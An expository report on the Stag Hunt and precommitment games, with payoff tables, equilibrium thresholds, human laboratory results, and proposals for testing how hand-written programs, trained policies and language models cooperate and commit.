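# The Stag Hunt and precommitment games as tests of cooperation and commitment in programmed agents

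## The two games and the programs that play them

The Stag Hunt is a game for two players in which both do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. A precommitment game adds a stage before a game like this, when a player can bind itself to a move or to a rule for choosing one. Game theorists mostly use such games to think about people, firms and states, but the games can also test computer programs. A tester gives a program the payoffs, lets it play, and sees whether it cooperates and whether it commits itself in advance. Three small payoff tables cover most of the game theory needed to interpret the results.

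### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a short passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about early humans hunting a deer. Each man knew that he had to stay at his post for them to catch it. But if a hare ran within reach, he chased it and, once he had caught it, "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". Rousseau attributes this to a lack of foresight, since these men gave no thought even to the next day. Nobody in his story wonders what the others will do. The number of hunters is not specified, and the hare appears by chance during the hunt.

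In his lecture *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) gave the game a standard form. Two hunters each choose once between deer and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses deer gets 4 if the other also chooses deer and 0 otherwise. This report calls the moves Stag and Hare and assumes that the players choose without seeing each other's choice.

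| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a payoff table, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

A best reply is the move that pays a player most, given what the other player does. Against Stag the best reply is Stag, because 4 beats 3. Against Hare it is Hare, because 3 beats 0. From best replies it is a short step to the central idea of the field, the Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a set of strategies, one per player, such that each is optimal against the others held fixed. To find the equilibria of a small table, go through the cells and ask whether either player would gain by changing its own move alone. If both play Stag, a player who switches drops from 4 to 3. If both play Hare,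 a player who switches drops from 3 to 0. Both cells are equilibria. The other two are not: the lone stag hunter would rather have gone for a hare, and the hare hunter would rather have joined in. (There is one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with particular probabilities.)

So far only the order of the payoffs matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a stag hunt that pays 100 for a shared deer, 99 for a hare and 1 for a wasted day, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as versions with less extreme payoffs. The sizes matter when a player has to weigh probabilities. With the payoffs in the table, a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare expects 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare, and therefore hunts hare. The payoffs determine the threshold p*, which is how confident a hunter must be that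 the partner will choose Stag before Stag becomes the better reply.

In the Stag Hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner. A player that is sure its partner will hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. It may still choose Hare because it is unsure of the partner, or because it suspects that the partner is unsure of it. Hare is then a sensible move, which makes the game awkward as a test, because playing Hare does not show that a program is selfish or even mistaken.

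### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Two other games help show what is peculiar about the Stag Hunt. The better known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A tournament of programs held on the discussion site LessWrong in 2011 provides a convenient set of payoffs for it. *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, the call for entries by a user named prase, set them as follows.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
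|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defect earns more than Cooperate whether the other player cooperates (7 against 4) or defects (1 against 0). Game theorists say that one move dominates another when it does better whatever the opponent does, and as Nash observed, no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both cooperated. Trust does not remove the temptation to defect, since a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate gains 3 points by defecting, compared with only 1 for a player who expects defection.

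Chicken differs from this in one cell. *New prisoner's dilemma and chicken tournament*, a proposal for a follow-up on the same site, replaced the payoff for mutual defection with a penalty of 7 points and left the rest alone. (The organiser received fewer than eight entries and called it off, so only the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs come from a tournament that took place.)

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
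|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 0 | −7, −7 |

In Chicken, defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but the best reply to a defector is now to yield and take 0. If neither player randomises, there are two equilibria, and in each of them one player defects while the other yields. The difficulty is that both players want to avoid the crash, but each wants the other to yield. The organiser expected the game to attract "bully" strategies, which makes sense, because an opponent who believes that a program will defect regardless does best to yield.

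Small changes in a situation can turn one of these games into another. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, works through David Hume's example of two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so rowing is worthwhile only if the other man rows too, and the game is a Stag Hunt. If they sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and both are very tired and have no particular reason to cross the lake that night, each would rather rest whatever the other does. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, each would rather row whatever the other does, and Skyrms calls this game the Prisoner's Delight. Anyone who tests a program on a story like this needs to check which game it describes.

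Skyrms showed in the 2001 lecture that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can amount to a Stag Hunt, and the 2011 payoffs confirm this. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, and that a player must either always defect or play "Trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

- Two Trigger players earn 4 a round, or 10 in expectation.
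- A constant defector who meets Trigger earns 7 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 7 + 1.5 = 8.5. The Trigger player gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5.
- Two constant defectors earn 1 a round, or 2.5.

Trigger is the best reply to Trigger (10 against 8.5), and constant defection is the best reply to constant defection (2.5 against 1.5). These payoffs form a Stag Hunt, with Trigger in the place of Stag. The temptation to defect against a Trigger player is gone as long as the chance of another round stays above one half, but a player still needs some confidence that its partner is also playing Trigger. Skyrms concludes that repetition transforms the problem of cooperation without solving it. This seems a good reason to use the Stag Hunt as a test, since a program that resists temptation may still fail to cooperate because it doubts its partner.

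### Commitment

Committing means giving up the freedom to choose later. This can benefit a player in a game, because other players respond to the options that player has left. Someone acting alone seems only to lose by it, since they could keep an option and not use it.

The stock example is the Spanish conqueror Cortez, who landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, his soldiers could no longer retreat, so they had nothing better to do than fight. Cortez also made sure that the Aztecs saw the fire. They concluded that a commander who destroyed his means of escape must have good reason for confidence, and they withdrew to the hills. Whether or not it happened quite that way, the same logic applies to the Chicken table. If the row player deletes Cooperate from its own options in full view of the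 column player, the column player must choose between 0 and −7. It takes the 0, and the row player gets 7, the best payoff in the table, by giving up an option. If the column player had not seen the deletion, it would have had no new reason to yield, and the row player might well have been stuck with −7.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory around moves of this sort, and a precommitment game makes room for them in the rules. It consists of a base game, such as any of the three above, and an earlier stage at which one or more players may bind themselves. "Precommitment game" is not the name of one standard game in the way that "Stag Hunt" is. It covers a family, and the members differ in ways that change the outcome:

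- One player may have the chance to bind itself, or both may.
- The commitment may be unconditional, a binding promise to make one fixed move, or conditional, a binding rule that makes the move depend on what the other player does or on the rule it has adopted.
- The other player may or may not see the commitment before choosing.
- Binding oneself may be free, or it may cost something.

A commitment binds a player to what it says it will do. If the player states an intention but remains free to act otherwise, it has only made an announcement, which economists call cheap talk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that players in the Stag Hunt may still reassure each other by talking, even though they cannot commit themselves to what they say. A test that confuses announcements with commitments will credit a program with binding itself when it has only stated an intention.

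### Programmed agents

A programmed agent is a player whose choice comes out of a procedure. The procedure can take several forms.

Hand-written code is the simplest kind of program that plays these games. The rules of the 2011 tournament define a strategy as a program that a contestant submits or that the organiser writes from the contestant's instructions. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's previous move, took only 29 characters in the language Mathematica.

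A trained policy is a rule that a learning algorithm has adjusted until it scores well. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents. They used evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best candidates, and particle swarm algorithms, which move a group of candidates through the possible settings towards good ones. People choose the policy's form and its training opponents, and the algorithm sets the numbers in the policy.

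The remaining kind of program is a language model. The tester describes the game in a prompt and asks for a move. Nobody has written a rule for the Stag Hunt into the model, and its answer may change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next.

Programs have some advantages over people as subjects for these tests. A tester can fix a program's rule so that learning or boredom doesn't change its play during a test, and can save the program to run again years later. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a rerun of a famous contest that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. It also describes a library of more than 250 strategies, some of them trained, that can all play one another.

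Programs can be copied, which allows experiments that nobody could run on people. If a program does not randomise, two exact copies of it with the same information must make the same move. In the Stag Hunt they will get either 4 each or 3 each, and neither can hunt stag alone. Playing Hare against a copy may still be justified, since the program may not have been told that it is facing one. The rules of the 2011 tournament withheld that information.

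Programs can also be inspected. A tester can read the reasoning behind a move in short hand-written code, but has to guess at it with people. *Decision Theories*, a series of posts by the LessWrong writer orthonormal, goes further and describes a hypothetical tournament in which the programs receive each other's source code. They carry no memories from round to round, and the payoffs depend only on their outputs. The setting is artificial in order to remove real-world complications, such as whether a player's perceptions and memories are accurate. In the 2011 tournament, by contrast, programs could remember the earlier turns of a match but could not read their opponents' code. Inspection is much harder with trained policies, and a tester can learn very little about a language model's next move by reading its parameters.

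Payoffs in textbook game theory represent what a player prefers, but in a test of programs they are points assigned by the tester, and nothing guarantees that a program plays to earn them. The 2011 tournament, for example, automatically included a program that cooperated or defected with equal probability, regardless of the points. Calling a move a mistake makes sense only if somebody wrote, trained or prompted the program to score well.

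With that proviso, the tests examine whether a program cooperates when cooperation is safe only if its partner also cooperates, and whether it commits itself when doing so is to its advantage. Neither cooperating nor committing is right in every game. Stag is a poor choice against a partner known to hunt hares. A player that commits unconditionally to Cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while its opponent remains free to choose, can expect the opponent to defect and get 7, leaving the player with 0. A good test of commitment therefore includes games in which the program should refuse to commit.

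## Setting the payoffs of the Stag Hunt

Hare can be a sensible move, so a tester learns little from seeing a program play it unless the tester knows how confident in its partner the program would have needed to be to choose Stag. That threshold depends on the payoffs, which the tester sets.

### The threshold

Write *a* for what each player gets when both hunt stag, *b* for what a player gets by hunting stag alone, *c* for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and *d* for what each gets when both hunt hare. The game is a Stag Hunt as long as *a* > *c*, *d* > *b* and *a* > *d*. Suppose a player thinks that its partner will hunt stag with probability *p*. On average Stag then earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and Hare earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Stag is the better reply when

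*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*),

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

Both differences in the formula are losses from choosing the wrong reply. A player that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare gets *d* − *b* less than it would have by hunting hare, and a player that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag gets *a* − *c* less than it would have by hunting stag. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more confident a player must be that its partner will hunt stag before it does the same. Doubling every payoff, or adding 100 to each, does not change p*. The threshold is also the probability of hunting stag in the random-move equilibrium mentioned in the previous section. If both players hunt stag with probability p*, neither can gain by changing.

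Three tables show how far the threshold can move. The first is the main table from the previous section. The big-stag table differs from it only in raising the payoff for a shared stag to 10. The third table comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, and Gold and Colman (2018) use it as their standard example in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*.

| Table | Both Stag (*a*) | Stag alone (*b*) | Hare against Stag (*c*) | Both Hare (*d*) | p* |
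|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 |
| Big-stag | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3/(7 + 3) = 0.30 |
| Aumann's | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7/(1 + 7) = 0.875 |

In the big-stag table, a program that maximizes its expected points plays Stag whenever it puts the chance of its partner playing Stag above 30%. At a 50% chance, for example, it expects 5 points from Stag and 3 from Hare. Playing Stag is therefore weak evidence of trust. Playing Hare would be more informative, because such a program does so only if it puts the chance of Stag below 30%.

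In Aumann's table, Stag is worth an average of 4.5 and Hare 7.5 against a partner that tosses a coin. A program that maximizes its expected points hunts stag only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its partner will too. A program that is 80% sure still hunts hare, though most people would call it trusting. Choosing Stag is therefore strong evidence that a program is confident in its partner, but choosing Hare reveals very little about how much it trusts its partner.

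### Which equilibrium is the rational one

To use the threshold, a player needs a separate estimate of what its partner will do. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this problem in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which contains the two standard solutions.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium. Both players hunting stag is payoff-dominant in every Stag Hunt, because *a* > *d*. In a symmetric game with two moves, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its move is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to make either move. Stag is therefore risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5, and Hare is risk-dominant when p* is above 0.5. The two criteria select the same equilibrium in the big-stag table and different ones in the main table and Aumann's.

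Payoff dominance is intuitively appealing because both players prefer the same outcome, neither gains by leaving it, and each knows that the other knows this. Harsanyi and Selten gave it priority over risk dominance, which they thought mattered only where players are uncertain about one another. But Gold and Colman explain that Harsanyi and Selten added this priority as an axiom, which they regarded as a temporary workaround. Harsanyi later dropped the axiom after Aumann argued that even a promise to hunt stag may give the partner no information.

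The usual assumptions of game theory give a player no reason to hunt stag. A player should hunt stag if it has reason to expect its partner to, but the partner's choice depends in the same way on what it expects of the player. Gold and Colman show that this circularity does not arise from the safety of hare. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Practically everyone picks High, and hesitating would seem strange, but the standard assumptions imply only that High is best if the partner picks High.

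Risk dominance avoids the circle by treating the partner's two moves as equally likely when nothing favours either. Gold and Colman object that the partner does not choose at random. They are criticising the use of this reasoning in Hi-Lo, but the objection also applies here. If the even-odds assumption justified Hare in the main table, the partner could work that out and would hunt hare for certain, which contradicts the assumption. This criticism of the reasoning seems right, but it weakens the conclusion less, because Hare is also the best reply to a partner who is certain to hunt hare. The objection no longer applies if the player has evidence about its partner, such as a record of how often programs from the same pool have hunted stag, because the player then has no need to assume even odds.

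Team reasoning is a third answer. An ordinary reasoner asks what it wants and how to get it, given what it expects the others to do. A team reasoner asks "What do *we* want?" and then what its own part in that would be. In any Stag Hunt one pair of moves is best for both players, so each team reasoner finds that pair and plays its half, whatever the value of p*.

This is different from caring about the partner, which does not solve the problem. Suppose that each player in the main table gives equal weight to both players' points. Both Stag is still worth 4 and both Hare 3, but a mismatch is now worth 1.5 to each of them. The threshold falls from 0.75 to 1.5/(2.5 + 1.5) = 0.375, but both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to hunt hare gets 3 by hunting hare and only 1.5 by hunting stag.

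The main difficulty with team reasoning is that it recommends Stag only when both players are known to reason as a team. A team reasoner who plays Stag against an ordinary hare hunter gets 0. A player who was unsure what the partner would do is now unsure how the partner thinks, which is not obviously progress. Theorists also disagree about why anyone should think of themselves as part of a team. The economist Michael Bacharach, who developed much of the theory, treated this as a psychological matter of how a person happens to frame the situation. Others hoped to prove that identifying with the group is rational. Gold and Colman, who defend team reasoning, think the obstacles to such a proof probably can't be overcome, and they look to morality for the reason instead.

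Team reasoning also favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, where mutual cooperation yields 8 points in total, against 7 when one player defects and 2 when both do. A program that maximises the team's total will therefore cooperate, while a program that merely trusts its partner would defect. A tester who suspects team reasoning can check for it by having the program play this game.

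### How people respond to the payoffs

Laboratory subjects follow neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance consistently. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), the most useful synthesis, pooled the raw data of eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects and 18 combinations of payoffs. It found that the share choosing Stag rises as p* falls, which the paper expresses in terms of Stag's "basin of attraction", 1 − p*. But the relation was loose. Among treatments with p* between 0.5 and 0.9, the share choosing Stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

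Most of the earlier experiments had used a narrow range of thresholds, so the same economists ran a new one. Seventy students at Brown University played 15 rounds, each with a new partner, and in every round they played 16 Stag Hunts side by side. Both Stag always paid 90 points and both Hare always paid 60. Only the payoffs for mismatched moves varied. One game from one round, picked at random, decided what each student earned. Six of the 16 games give the picture:

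| Hare against Stag | Stag alone | p* | Chose Stag, round 1 | Chose Stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance fits the last column. Payoff dominance predicts values close to 100% throughout, while risk dominance predicts high values in the first three rows and low ones in the rest. More students hunted stag at a threshold of 0.80 than at 0.47, where Stag was risk-dominant. The games at 0.44 and 0.47 have almost the same threshold, but Stag was more than twice as common in the game where a lone stag hunter lost 20 points as in the one where it lost 40. Groups also differed a lot. In one game with a threshold of 0.43, the share choosing Stag rose above 90% in one session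 and fell below 20% in another.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether a dislike of risk explained the students' choices. They paid another 70 students in chances of winning a fixed $35, so that a player with 60 points had a 60% chance of the money. Because there was only one prize to win or lose, a dislike of uneven payouts should not affect the choice. By the last round, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

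The setting affected choices more than students' attitudes to risk did. When new groups of students played the game with the 0.62 threshold without 15 other games on the screen, Stag was much more common and became more so with experience, although Hare was risk-dominant. Games on a shared screen also seemed to affect each other. In the first round, students chose Stag more often in a game when the neighbouring games had low thresholds.

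p* explains a good deal of human play, but two games with the same p* can still produce different behaviour. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) studied this in an earlier experiment, *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. They held p* at 0.8 and varied how much a player lost by not choosing the best reply. Each of three treatments had 64 subjects, who played 75 rounds. If the difference between the both-Stag and both-Hare payoffs in each treatment is counted as one unit, a player who hunted stag against a hare hunter lost 8 units in one treatment, 0.8 in another and 0.36 in the third. The loss from hunting hare against a stag hunter was always a quarter as large, which kept p* at 0.8.

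Subjects chose Stag less often in treatments where mistakes cost more, which would not have happened if only the threshold mattered. In the pooled data, 31% of subjects chose Stag in the eighth round of the treatment where mistakes cost the most, compared with 55% in the middle treatment and 71% where mistakes cost the least. The 71% figure includes subjects from a later experiment that used equivalent payoffs.

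It is less clear that the penalty for mistakes was the cause. In the treatment with the largest penalty, the payoff to Stag could vary nine times as widely as the payoff to Hare, compared with one and a half times in the treatment with the smallest, so Hare was also relatively safer. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the two factors. It found that raising the penalty for a wrong reply had no effect on how often people chose each move when relative riskiness was held constant, but changing relative riskiness at a constant penalty had a sharp effect. This suggests that people react to how risky Stag looks, which p* captures only in part.

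### More than two hunters

Rousseau's hunters were a group, and groups find the game much harder. The classic evidence is the experiment that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) describes the design and connects it to Rousseau's hunt. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Each therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

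The students started with widely scattered efforts, but within ten rounds 72% had dropped to the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7, the highest level, could not lower a student's payoff. By the fifth round 96% chose 7, so they probably had not misunderstood the game. When effort became costly again, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds.

Pairs did far better with the same payoffs. When two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. The collapse in large groups also took time, so it does not show that people distrust each other from the start. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, looked only at first-round choices in these and related games, and found that payoff dominance fitted them better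 than risk dominance did.

A short calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that *n* players must all hunt for the stag to be caught, and that each of the others hunts with probability *q*, independently. The chance that all of them hunt is *q* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. With the payoffs of the main table, Stag is the better reply only if

*q*^(*n* − 1) ≥ 0.75.

| Players | Required *q* |
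|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.994 |

In a group of ten, a player who thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hunt stag puts the chance of catching a stag at about 39% and should hunt hare. Even with the big-stag payoffs, ten players still need *q* to be about 0.87.

The Texas experiment fits this arithmetic fairly well. If the students had been able to choose only effort 1 or effort 7, the threshold for a pair would have been 0.5. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 would have had to choose 7 with a probability of about 0.95. The outcome also depends heavily on the rule that one shirker ruins the hunt. In related experiments that Crawford describes, pay depended on the middle effort in a group of nine instead of the lowest. Those groups settled on the middle effort they had happened to start with instead of falling to the lowest level.

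Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails when the partners are identical copies of a program that does not randomise. A player that knows this about its nine partners can treat them as a single partner, and the requirement falls back to 0.75. People seem to simplify similarly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that models in which players treat the rest of the group as one person fit the data better. A tester who runs a group game should therefore say whether the program knows that its partners are copies.

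### Finding the switching point

One Stag Hunt shows only which side of one threshold a program is on, but a series with different payoffs can show where it switches from stag to hare. In a convenient series, players get 10 each for a shared stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hare hunter gets *h* whatever the partner does. The formula then reduces to p* = *h*/10, so using each whole number from 1 to 9 for *h* gives nine tables with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The big-stag table has *h* = 3.

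The tester should first tell the program how likely its partner is to hunt stag, for example by saying that the partner is drawn at random from a pool in which 65% of programs do so. A program that maximises its own expected points should then hunt stag up to *h* = 6 and hare from *h* = 7. If the program being tested switches at a different value, it is either miscalculating or playing for something other than its own points, and the tester needs to know this before drawing any conclusion about trust.

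The tester can then run the nine tables again without giving the program the information about the pool. If the program now hunts stag up to *h* = 4 and hare from *h* = 5, it put the chance that the other player would choose Stag at 40% or more in the table with *h* = 4 and at 50% or less in the table with *h* = 5. These estimates don't establish one fixed level of trust, because a sensible program may expect more stag hunting in the tables where stag hunting is less risky, as the Brown students' choices suggest.

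Several rules leave a recognisable pattern in this part of the test:

| Moves across the nine tables | Rules that would produce them |
|---|---|
| Stag in all nine | Payoff dominance, or team reasoning |
| Hare in all nine | Choosing the move with the better worst case, or near-certainty that the partner will hunt hare |
| Stag up to *h* = 4, Hare from *h* = 6 | Risk dominance (at *h* = 5 the moves are tied) |
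| Several switches back and forth | Random choice, or attention to something other than p* |

Different rules can produce the same pattern of choices. A program that weighs its partner's points equally with its own has a threshold of *h*/20 in these tables. If it also assumes its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, it will hunt stag in all nine, just as a team reasoner would. The known pool can distinguish these rules. If 30% of the pool hunts stag, the unselfish program hunts stag when *h* is below 6 and hare when it is above 6. A program that follows payoff dominance as a fixed rule ignores the pool and hunts stag throughout.

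Repeating a few thresholds with different losses is also useful, because people's choices depend on more than p*. The main table pays 4/0/3/3, in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. A table that pays 4/−9/0/3 has the same threshold of 0.75, but either kind of wrong reply loses four times as many points. A program that maximises expected points against the known pool will make the same move in both. A program that hunts stag in the first table and hare in the second is reacting to the size of the possible loss, as many people do.

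The order of the games can also distort the results. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who play a series of similar stag hunts converge on Stag when a convention emerges among them, so a choice late in a series may depend more on the earlier games than on the current payoffs. When testing a program, an experimenter can prevent this by clearing its memory before each payoff table and shuffling the order of the tables. If the program randomises, the experimenter can play each table many times and record the share of Stag choices. The switching point is then where that share falls below one half.

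## Adding a stage at which a player can commit

Varying the payoffs of the Stag Hunt shows how much doubt about its partner a program will tolerate. A commitment stage can remove that doubt, because a hunter that knows its partner is bound to Stag doesn't have to guess what the partner will choose. To build such a stage, a tester has to decide who may commit, what they may commit to, and what the other player sees.

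### Leaders and followers

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game theory paper on commitment devices, cites Thomas Schelling's work from 1956 and 1960 as the source of the idea that players can gain by committing themselves. Schelling was interested in bargaining. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $250,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so neither has an obvious reason to give way. Now suppose the buyer makes it impossible for himself to pay more than $205,000, and the seller knows this. The seller can then either take $205,000 or keep the house, and is better off selling.

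*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) draws two conditions for commitment from Schelling's work. The commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must learn of it reliably. If the buyer could still find another $20,000, the seller would wait for it. If the seller never heard about the limit, he might hold out for $240,000 and lose the sale.

A player can meet the first condition by having an agent play the game under irreversible instructions, which commits the player to the strategy they specify. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as everyday examples. A program that nobody can alter once the game begins is also such an agent, and a later section covers opponents that can read its code.

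The standard model of commitment predates Schelling's work. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described two firms that choose how much to produce, one after the other. The leader chooses first, and the follower sees that choice and responds. Suppose that production is free and that the price is 12 minus the total number of units on sale. If the firms choose at the same time, then in equilibrium each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

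If one firm leads by producing *q* units, the other earns most by producing (12 − *q*)/2. The price is then also (12 − *q*)/2, so the leader earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is largest at *q* = 6. The follower produces 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 to the follower's 9. Compared with both firms choosing at the same time, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7.

The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. A follower who expected this cut would produce more than 3, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

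The same backward reasoning works for a payoff table. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each possible commitment, then picks the commitment whose reply gives the leader the most. When the leader commits to a single move, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) call the result a pure-commitment equilibrium in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. If the follower has two equally good replies, the result can depend on which it picks, so a tester should avoid payoffs that create such ties.

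In one example, the leader can benefit from committing to a move that looks like a mistake. The move earns it one point less than its other move, whatever the opponent does. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays the better move and gets 1 point, while the opponent gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to the worse move, the opponent's best reply changes. The leader then gets 2 points and the opponent gets 1, so the opponent would have been better off not seeing the commitment.

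### Three games and two kinds of commitment

The next decision is whether the leader may make only unconditional commitments or also conditional ones, such as "I cooperate if you do, and otherwise I defect". A conditional commitment works only if the leader moves after the follower or some mechanism carries out the commitment once the follower has chosen. The table applies both kinds of commitment to the Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken payoffs from the opening section, with the leader's payoff listed first.

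| Game | Unconditional commitment | Conditional commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | To Stag: follower plays Stag, **4, 4** | "Stag if you play Stag, otherwise Hare": follower plays Stag, **4, 4** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | To Cooperate: follower defects, **0, 7** | "Cooperate if you do, otherwise Defect": follower cooperates, **4, 4** |
| Chicken | To Defect: follower cooperates, **7, 0** | "Cooperate if you do, otherwise Defect": follower cooperates, **4, 4** |

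In the Stag Hunt, the follower gets 4 for joining the leader and 3 for hunting a hare, so it joins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the leader commits unconditionally to cooperating, the follower does better by defecting, but under the conditional rule the follower gets 4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In Chicken, the leader would get 4 with the conditional rule, but it gets 7 by committing to Defect.

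The rules look alike, but the games differ in which parts of the rule the leader must be bound to keep. *Strategic moves and commitment*, an online teaching text, describes conditional moves as threats and promises, and warns that neither works if carrying it out is too damaging to the player who made it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader would do better to break its promise, because defecting against a cooperator scores 7 rather than 4. It would do better to carry out its threat, because defecting against a defector scores 1 rather than 0. In Chicken it would do better to break both, as carrying out the threat loses it 7 points. In the Stag Hunt it has no reason to break either. Stag is the best reply to Stag, and Hare is the best reply to Hare, so a player that moves second will follow the rule without being forced to.

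The three games test different abilities. In the Stag Hunt, a leader needs to see that committing to cooperate will reassure its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it needs to reject an unconditional commitment to cooperate and recognise the value of a conditional one. Chicken tests whether a program will use commitment to take a larger share when it leads, and whether it will yield to a committed leader when it follows. A program that commits to the cooperative move whenever it can gets 4 in the Stag Hunt but 0 in each of the other games. One that always commits to the uncooperative move gets 3 in the Stag Hunt, 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 7 in Chicken, so its average is higher even though it fails to use commitment to secure cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

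A tester should also decide whether a rule may use chance, because this matters a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the leader commits to cooperate with a probability of 30% if the follower cooperates, and to defect if the follower defects. The follower expects 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate. The leader then expects 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.1. A leader that finds this rule has understood commitment very well, but few people would call it cooperative. In the Stag Hunt, the leader gains nothing from such a rule, because it loses a point whenever it leaves a stag hunter alone.

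In the Stag Hunt the leader and follower each get 4 points, so the tester can assign the roles at random without favouring either player. In Chicken the leader gets 7 points more than the follower. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies players who can choose to move early, which forces the opponent to respond, or late, which lets them respond to the opponent. If both players may commit at once, neither can count on being the leader, a problem covered in its own section.

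Committing first can also be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock will lose to paper. A game like this is a useful control, since a program that commits here probably does so without regard to whether it helps.

### What if the follower makes a mistake?

The results in the table assume that the follower replies correctly. Suppose instead that it makes the wrong reply with probability *e*. A leader committed to Stag in the main table then expects 4(1 − *e*), compared with a certain 3 for hunting hare. Committing to Stag is better when

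4(1 − *e*) > 3, that is, when *e* < 0.25.

This matches the threshold of 0.75 for hunting stag without any commitment. But an uncommitted hunter has to judge whether its partner trusts it and believes that the trust is mutual, while a leader that has committed only has to judge whether its partner can tell that 4 is more than 3. Most partners should meet that second condition much more easily.

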